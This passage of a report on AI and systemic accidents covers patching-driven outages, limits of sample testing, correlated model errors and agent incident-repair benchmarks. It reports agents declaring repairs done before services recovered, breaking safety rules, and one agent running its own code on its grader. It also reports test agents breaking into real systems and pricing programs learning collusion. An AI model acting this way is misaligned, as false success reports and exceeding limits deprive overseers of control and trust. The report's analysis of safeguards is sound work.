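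Reliance on a few suppliers makes both accidents and attacks more harmful. A fault in a program that millions of computers share can disable them all, and so can an intruder who takes over its updates. Reducing that reliance would help against both, which weakens the idea that a government must choose between preventing accidents and preventing attacks.

A single event can also have features of both an accident and an attack. NotPetya infected the Russian oil company Rosneft, which suggests that it spread further than its makers intended. Navinder Sarao's deception of other traders may have contributed to a flash crash that he had no evident wish to cause. In July 2026, AI agents that companies were testing broke into real systems. No human attacker directed the intrusions, so judged by intent they were accidents, even though the agents used the methods of an attack.

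Zwetsloot and Dafoe's objection also has a weakness. An investigator can find some commercial pressure behind almost any failure, so structural causes alone cannot explain why one company fails and its competitor does not. Intent still matters for deciding whom to prosecute and whether someone is likely to repeat the harm on purpose. Structural causes are more useful for deciding what to change when the same kind of failure keeps occurring at different companies.

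### Did hurried patching cause the outages of November 2026?

Efforts to prevent attacks can cause accidents. After the outages of November 2026, Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said officials had examined them closely and ruled out cyberattacks. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports his explanation that companies were patching vulnerabilities "on much larger scale" than before. AI models had found thousands of vulnerabilities in the preceding months, which left administrators with more patches to install and less time to prepare each one.

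The causes that the organisations gave offer limited support:

| Outage | Stated cause | Does it fit hurried patching? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 12 November | Defect in a July correction, with heavy traffic and missing servers | Partly, since the defect came from a correction |
| US air traffic, 13 November | Flood of traffic after a router installation | No, the contractor was replacing equipment |
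| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Internal software bug | Unclear |
| United Airlines, 16 November | Technology problem lasting about 30 minutes | Unclear |
| National Security Agency, 17 November | Unspecified technical problem | Unclear |

Microsoft's case is the closest, but the company installed its correction over several weeks, and the defect then stayed hidden for more than three months. That is weak evidence of a rush in November. Walker says software patching is the usual explanation for the outages, but none of the company statements in the same article mentions a security patch. Clayton may have seen evidence that the companies have not published.

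Markwayne Mullin, the US homeland security secretary, suggested instead that AI systems able to write and change code could be contributing to the outages. Microsoft denied that AI played any part in its outage, and the published evidence does not link AI-written code to the others.

Downdetector's figures are also weak evidence against a general rise in outages. The 30-day count was three major outages, compared with a typical five, and widespread hurried patching should have raised that number. US problem reports did reach their highest weekly total in a year in the week to 16 November, but one failure at a company with hundreds of millions of users can cause such a peak.

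That comparison is less informative than it looks, because the number of outages varies by chance. If major outages occur independently at an average of five a month, three or fewer will occur in about 27 per cent of months. If hurried patching had raised the average to 7.5, three or fewer would occur in only 6 per cent of months. The count is therefore some evidence against a 50 per cent increase, but it cannot rule out a smaller one.

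Experts disagree less than they seem to about how these failures happen. David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, told Walker that organisations were cutting tests and safeguards to work faster and more cheaply. Liz Fong-Jones replied, in effect, that cascading failures have happened for decades and have nothing to do with AI-written code. Both can be right, because a rushed change can trigger a failure that an old weakness allows to spread. Prince Kohli, who runs a software testing company and so has an interest in the answer, told SiliconANGLE that firms often install fixes without fully understanding how they will affect connected systems.

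The claim is plausible but unproven for most of these outages, and on current evidence it is wrong for the air traffic failure. Companies could resolve much of the uncertainty by stating whether a security patch introduced each defect and how long they tested that patch compared with their usual practice.

### How long to test a patch

Even without a link to those outages, the conflict between speed and testing is real. An invented example shows how it works. Suppose that each day without a patch carries an expected attack loss of $1 million. Releasing the patch untested carries an expected outage loss of $20 million, and testing reduces this steadily. After *t* days of testing, the total expected loss in millions of dollars is:

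Loss = t + 20e^(−0.5t)

More testing is worthwhile as long as it reduces the outage loss faster than the attack loss grows. After a delay of t days, the outage loss is falling by 10e^(−0.5t) million dollars a day, and the attack loss is growing by 1 million a day. These rates are equal when e^(−0.5t) is 0.1, at a delay of 4.6 days.

Now suppose that AI tools help attackers find flaws, and the attack risk rises to $5 million a day:

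| | Attack risk of $1 million a day | Attack risk of $5 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| **Best delay** | 4.6 days | 1.4 days |
| **Expected attack loss** | $4.6 million | $6.9 million |
| **Expected outage loss** | $2 million | $10 million |
| **Total** | $6.6 million | $16.9 million |

The expected outage loss rises fivefold, in step with the attack risk, even though the company has made the best choice available. Keeping the old delay of 4.6 days would cost $25 million in total, and releasing the patch untested would cost $20 million. More outages from patches would therefore not prove that companies had become careless.

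It would not prove that they had chosen well either, because a supplier may not bear the whole loss. Suppose the supplier bears all of the loss from an attack, because customers would blame it, but only a tenth of the loss from an outage. The expected outage loss from an untested patch then costs the supplier $2 million instead of $20 million. Its best choice is to release the patch at once, even at the original attack risk of $1 million a day. The total expected outage loss rises from $2 million to $20 million, and customers bear $18 million of it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had this kind of structural cause in mind.

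Better testing eases the conflict. With an attack risk of $5 million a day, tests that reduced the outage risk twice as fast would leave the best delay at 1.4 days but halve the expected outage loss to $5 million. A staged rollout could do more. If releasing the patch over six hours cut the outage loss from $20 million to $2 million, the company could start immediately and face at most another $1.25 million in attack risk while the last machines waited. This works only for faults that appear within six hours, and Microsoft's July defect took longer to appear.

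The example also treats the daily attack risk as constant. In practice, the risk to unpatched machines often jumps when a patch comes out, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. More than three months before the NotPetya attack, Microsoft had released a patch for the main flaw the malware exploited. Installing it everywhere would have slowed NotPetya but not stopped it, because the malware could also spread with stolen passwords. In the example, two weeks of testing reduce the expected outage loss to less than $20,000, so waiting three months adds almost no reliability and leaves the company exposed to attack for longer.

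## How learning components change the risk

Few published accident reports concern learning components, so most of the evidence about how they change the risk comes from experiments.

### Testing by sampling

Engineers can inspect fixed code line by line, and for a small critical program they can sometimes prove that it meets its specification for every possible input. A learned model's behaviour depends on a huge number of values set during training, which engineers cannot read as they would read code. The model also often lacks a complete specification, because engineers tend to use learning where they cannot write the rules down. They mostly test it by running it on many sample cases and counting the failures.

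Showing that failures are very rare takes a great many cases. If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, engineers need enough trials to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 / p

Engineers need about 3 million trials without a failure to show that a learning component fails less than once in a million trials. One failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million. At one trial a minute, 3 million trials take almost six years, although engineers can run simulated trials in parallel.

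The result also holds only for conditions like those tested. A model trained on data from a factory's old equipment may become less accurate when the factory changes its process, a problem called drift. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies, lists drift among the risks of using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.

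Random trials can also miss failures that a deliberate search would find. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes an experiment in which Uesato and colleagues searched for disturbances that would make a trained program fail, and found failures that random disturbances would almost never have produced. Such a search gives engineers failures to correct, but it does not measure how often the program will fail in use.

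Learning components differ from fixed code less in practice than in principle. Nobody had proved FirstEnergy's alarm software correct, and its race condition stayed hidden until the 2003 blackout. But once GE's engineers found the error, they knew which code to correct. A model's mistake may have no single location, and retraining to remove it can change how the model behaves in other situations.

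### Models that make the same mistake

A backup model is useful only if it is right when the main model is wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two language models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, using results from two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random guessing |
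|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A company that buys from two leading suppliers may therefore get less protection than it expects.

Part of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two good models can both give the right answer and be counted as sharing an error, which would make accurate models look more alike. The measure also leaves out how often two models fail on the same question.

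Other tests suggest that this happens often. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all failed on 160 of about 12,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, there would almost certainly have been no such questions, even if each model had got half the 12,000 wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, although the best single model scored 90.5 per cent and at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. Weaker models may simply have outvoted the best one, but the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average.

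Dietterich recommended building AI systems from several different models so that one model's critical error would matter less. These results suggest that the benefit is smaller than he might have hoped. They also weaken the case for having one model check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge overrated less accurate models, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given.

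### Why randomness does not make errors independent

Developers usually build some randomness into a language model, so it can answer the same question differently each time. The errors of identical backups are still linked, because some cases are harder than others.

Let *q* be the chance that the model gets a particular case wrong. Two separate answers to that case are both wrong with a chance of *q*². Averaged over all cases, the chance is:

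P(both wrong) = (average of q)² + variance of q

The variance is zero only if every case is equally hard. Suppose that the model always succeeds on 99 per cent of cases but fails nine times in ten on the remaining 1 per cent:

- A single answer is wrong in 9,000 cases in a million.
- If errors were independent, two answers would both be wrong in 81 cases in a million.
- In fact, both are wrong in 8,100 cases in a million, a hundred times as many.

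The same arithmetic helps explain why the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed together. Randomness still has some value because, unlike a second copy of a fixed program, a second answer from this model corrects one hard case in ten. It helps most when the model's answers are split between right and wrong, and hardly at all when they are consistently wrong. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that changing a model's randomness settings or instructions did not eliminate the similarity among its outputs.

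### Programs that learn from one another

A program that keeps learning while in use adapts to its surroundings, which may include other programs that are adapting to it. Calvano and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had simple learning programs set prices against one another in a simulated market. Without communicating or being programmed to do so, the programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level. They also learned to respond when one program cut its price, by cutting their own prices and then gradually returning to the higher price.

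The experiment shows that a group of programs can behave in a way that no developer would find by testing one program alone. However, high prices are not a systemic accident, and a simulated market is much simpler than a real one.

Learning can also make a system unstable even when each updated program passes a stability test against the old version of the other. Suppose that whenever one trading program moves a price by 1 cent, a second moves it another 0.8 cents in the same direction, and the first responds to the second in the same way. Each round of responses is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 times the size of the one before, so the disturbance dies out. If both programs learn to respond with 1.1 cents instead of 0.8, testing either one against the old version of the other gives a ratio of 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, and the disturbance still dies out. When the two new versions run together, the ratio is 1.1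 × 1.1 = 1.21, so the disturbance grows by 21 per cent in every round.

A learning controller can also become unstable by itself. Williams and Yampolskiy describe bursting, a problem found in early adaptive controllers, which continually adjust their own model of the equipment they control. During a long quiet period, the readings varied too little to keep the model accurate, so its values drifted until the equipment began to oscillate. The oscillation produced more varied readings, which allowed the controller to correct its model, and the oscillation stopped. Months of calm were therefore no evidence that the controller was safe, because the calm was causing the drift.

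Engineers can avoid much of this by freezing a model before deploying it. Most AI agents run on frozen language models, though an agent can still change its behaviour by reading notes it saved earlier. A frozen model cannot adapt when conditions change, so its owner eventually has to replace it.

### New versions

When programmers update conventional code, a reviewer can read the lines that changed, but a new version of a learned model may respond differently even to inputs its developers did not mean to affect. If many companies use the same supplier, the change can reach all of them at once, as CrowdStrike's faulty file did.

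An average success rate can hide a change in how a learning component fails, and that change might call for different safeguards. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents repair faulty software. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 37 per cent of attempts and its successor, GPT-6 Sol, in 39 per cent. But running out of time caused a quarter to a third of the failures by the two GPT-6 models tested, compared with under a tenth for most of the other models.

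Evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one. GPT-6 Astra, the most successful model in that test, cost an average of $3.28 per attempt. At that price, 3 million attempts for each new version would cost about $10 million, which a large supplier could afford but few of its customers could.

Operators can release a new version of a model in stages and keep the old one ready, as they would with other software. They can do this only if the supplier lets them, which is one reason CISA advises them to negotiate control over AI features in their contracts. Central updates also let a supplier correct a dangerous mistake for every customer.

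### Does AI invite normal accidents?

Several researchers have applied Perrow's theory to these systems. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, argues that AI may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power. He gives four reasons:

- AI systems are opaque, so operators may not understand a failure or even recognise a near miss.
- They are tightly coupled and act quickly.
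- The people who build and run them have goals other than safety.
- Competition, especially between armed forces, encourages them to deploy systems too early.

Maas allows for exceptions. If a slow human organisation acts on a system's output, as a court does with a sentencing score, its staff have time to notice errors. In transport and infrastructure, everyone involved also has an interest in safety and a reason to share what they learn.

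Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) write in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* that AI is easy to obtain and its abilities are incomplete, because a model can fail on data unlike its training data. They also note that a faster system with the same error rate makes more errors in the same time. They did not expect severe accidents soon and described AI models at the time as "not tightly coupled" because few systems connected one model to another.

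That description no longer fits AI agents, as the deletion at PocketOS showed. It still fits much of industry, where, according to CISA, companies typically use language models in business networks rather than in the systems that run machinery. How tightly a model is coupled depends mainly on what its owner connects it to.

The argument from complexity is less convincing. Bianchi and colleagues cite the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, an early language model, but having many parts does not make a system complex in Perrow's sense. A large model that drafts text for a person to read has few ways to disrupt a power grid, while a small one with an administrator's permissions could disrupt everything the account can reach. Opacity matters more once a model has such permissions, because operators then need to understand quickly what it is doing.

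*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that disasters are often foreseeable, and that people knew of the hazards behind accidents such as Challenger and Fukushima but did not act on them for organisational and economic reasons. On this view, AI needs no new theory of accidents. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) similarly draws lessons for AI from system safety, a field that has dealt with automated control for decades.

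The incidents with agents so far support Kroll and colleagues, since excessive permissions, which contributed to the failures at both Amazon and PocketOS, are a long-known hazard. Maas's claim that large cascading errors are inevitable goes further than the evidence, because none of the eleven failures compared earlier began with a model's wrong output. His account of speed and opacity is more useful for judging how far a mistake could spread once somebody has ignored a known hazard.

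### The case for learned operators

Learned systems could also prevent accidents. They can sometimes cope with situations that the programmers of fixed rules did not foresee. They may also find faults faster than the engineers at NATS and Microsoft, who needed hours. In Fu and colleagues' tests, agents took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. Dietterich suggests that AI should also watch for near misses and signs of complacency among staff.

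The tests were easier than those accidents in one important respect, because the agents knew that something was wrong and that an hour would be enough to repair it. They were otherwise fairly realistic. Fu and colleagues planted faults in working copies of business software, such as an online shop and a messaging service, while simulated customers used them. They made 3,000 attempts at 20 tasks with ten models. An attempt succeeded only if:

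- the service recovered while customers kept using it;
- the repair lasted, for example through a restart;
- the agent had changed nothing outside its permitted limits.

The best model, at its best setting, succeeded 64.3 per cent of the time.

The agent often failed even after finding the fault. In 1,638 attempts it made every change in the reference solution, but 672 of these attempts still failed. In about half of those failures, the agent declared success before the service had recovered. Sometimes a queue was still draining, but more often the agent had not cleared damage left by the fault, such as duplicate records. Similarly, restoring DynamoDB's address did not end Amazon's 2025 outage. In nearly all the other failures, the agent broke a safety rule, often by continuing to adjust a setting it had already corrected.

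For the eight models with five effort settings, more computing effort raised the success rate only slightly, from 39.2 per cent at the lowest setting to 43.8 per cent at the highest, while the cost of an attempt more than doubled.

### Many faults at once

Operators in a real emergency may face several faults at once and must first work out which alarms come from which fault. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on this by planting about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at any time. Every two minutes, the agent received the alarms so far and could inspect or change the system.

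The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, earning most of its points by grouping alarms and locating faults. It combined rules for grouping alarms with a single request to a language model each time. A fixed set of rules with no language model came second overall and repaired the most faults in the main runs, at 2.4 per cent.

Four agent methods caused 24 to 51 per cent more disruption to customers than doing nothing when they used the language model Kimi K2.5, but reduced disruption when they used GPT-5.6 Luna. Each figure comes from only a few runs, so chance may explain part of the difference. The difference is still a reason to test the whole system again whenever its model changes.

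The benchmarks differ too much for a direct comparison, but success was far lower when many faults overlapped:

| Benchmark | What the agent faced | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| SREGym, as Tian and colleagues report it | One fault at a time | 78.5% of faults mitigated |
| Incident-Arena | One task, with strict checks on the repair | 64.3% of attempts successful |
| SRE-Marathon | About 60 overlapping faults | 2.4% of faults repaired |

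SRE-Marathon's result probably understates what agents can do, because Tian and colleagues used low-cost models and the benchmark removed each fault after 4 to 12 minutes whether or not the agent had repaired it. No human team attempted the same test. One method fully handled none of the faults in the main runs, but 6.7 per cent in shorter runs with ten faults and 16.7 per cent in shorter runs with five. The shorter runs differed in other ways too, so load may not explain the whole difference.

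In DBA-Bench, a database benchmark cited by Fu and colleagues, human administrators safely repaired 93.4 per cent of faults, compared with 17.9 per cent for the best automated method. On this evidence, agents are better suited to suggesting a diagnosis than to carrying out repairs alone.

### How far operators let AI act

Software companies already sell agents that investigate faults, and some of the agents can also repair them. *Causely* (2026), a study by a vendor of such software, describes these deployments as early and their performance in practice as an open question. Amazon's engineers reportedly let Kiro change a live service without intervention, but one incident is weak evidence of common practice.

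Industrial operators use AI more narrowly. CISA's guidance describes these typical uses:

| Part of the plant | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|
| Local controllers | Small trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state |
| Supervision of a process or site | Models that predict maintenance needs or advise operators |
| Business networks | Language models and agents that analyse data or improve workflows |

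The small models in local controllers are the most tightly coupled because they can act on equipment directly, but their tasks are narrow and relatively easy to test. Models that predict maintenance needs are much more loosely coupled. In the guidance's hypothetical example, a company wants a model to predict a generator's failure 30 days ahead. Staff would have weeks to check each warning, and the main risk would be replacing a part too soon.

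### Limits in ordinary code

Fixed code can block a model's dangerous commands regardless of why the model issued them. In SRE-Marathon, every change passed through a program that checked the change's target and limited how many the agent could make each time. Engineers can inspect such a program in a way they cannot inspect the model.

A separate limit also makes testing much easier. If a model issues a dangerous command in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks, and the limit lets through fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those commands, fewer than one task in a million ends in harm. Showing each of the two rates with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Showing that the model alone causes harm in fewer than one task in a million would take about 3 million. The calculation works only if engineers test the limit on the kinds of dangerous command the model actually issues.

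A limit on a learning component's actions can block only what its designers thought to forbid, and a long series of permitted changes can still do harm. An agent may also find a way around the limit. During the development of Incident-Arena, a flaw in the test environment let one agent run its own code on the system that graded it. Operators should therefore have someone try to break the limits before relying on them.

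### Reversible actions

An operator can let an agent act more freely if its mistakes are easy to undo. Ordinary code can save each setting before the agent changes it, then restore the old value if the service gets worse. Restoring data requires a copy that the agent has no permission to delete.

A reversible command can still have lasting effects in a tightly coupled system. Reconnecting a power line may take seconds, but if disconnecting it starts a cascade, restoring the grid can take most of a day. The operator needs to consider how quickly the effects spread as well as whether the agent can reverse the command.

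### Human approval

Bianchi and colleagues suggest a confirmation screen to loosen the coupling between a model and the equipment it controls. The delay gives a person time to stop a mistake, but it also limits how fast the system can work. If 50 agents each propose a change every two minutes and a person needs one minute to check each one, the operator needs 25 reviewers working without a break. With fewer, a queue will form, as it did for Waymo's remote staff.

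Reviewers may also stop paying attention. If one proposal in 1,000 is dangerous, each reviewer sees a dangerous one about every 17 working hours and approves nearly everything in between. Maas cites the Patriot missile crews in 2003 who trusted their automated system when it wrongly identified friendly aircraft as targets. He warns that a person in this position may do little more than take the blame.

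Approval is therefore most useful for rare actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting data. It cannot stop a cascade as fast as the one in Spain in 2025.

### Official guidance

CISA and its partners advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and to be cautious because problems can escalate before staff notice them. They are firmer about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial settings. The guidance is voluntary. It also recommends that operators:

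- test AI away from live equipment first;
- send data out to the AI system without giving it permanent access to the control network;
- record its actions under a separate identity;
- set thresholds at which control returns to ordinary automation or to people.

Returning to ordinary control is the most valuable of these measures because it works even if nobody understands why the model failed. It depends on staff who can still run the plant without AI, and according to the guidance, people lose manual skills when they rely on it. Operators would therefore need to practise these skills.

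The agencies also recommend continually updating models with new data. This reduces drift, but after each update, earlier tests are weaker evidence of how the model will behave. The guidance sets no minimum number of trials for a new version, so operators must decide how much testing is enough before it controls equipment.
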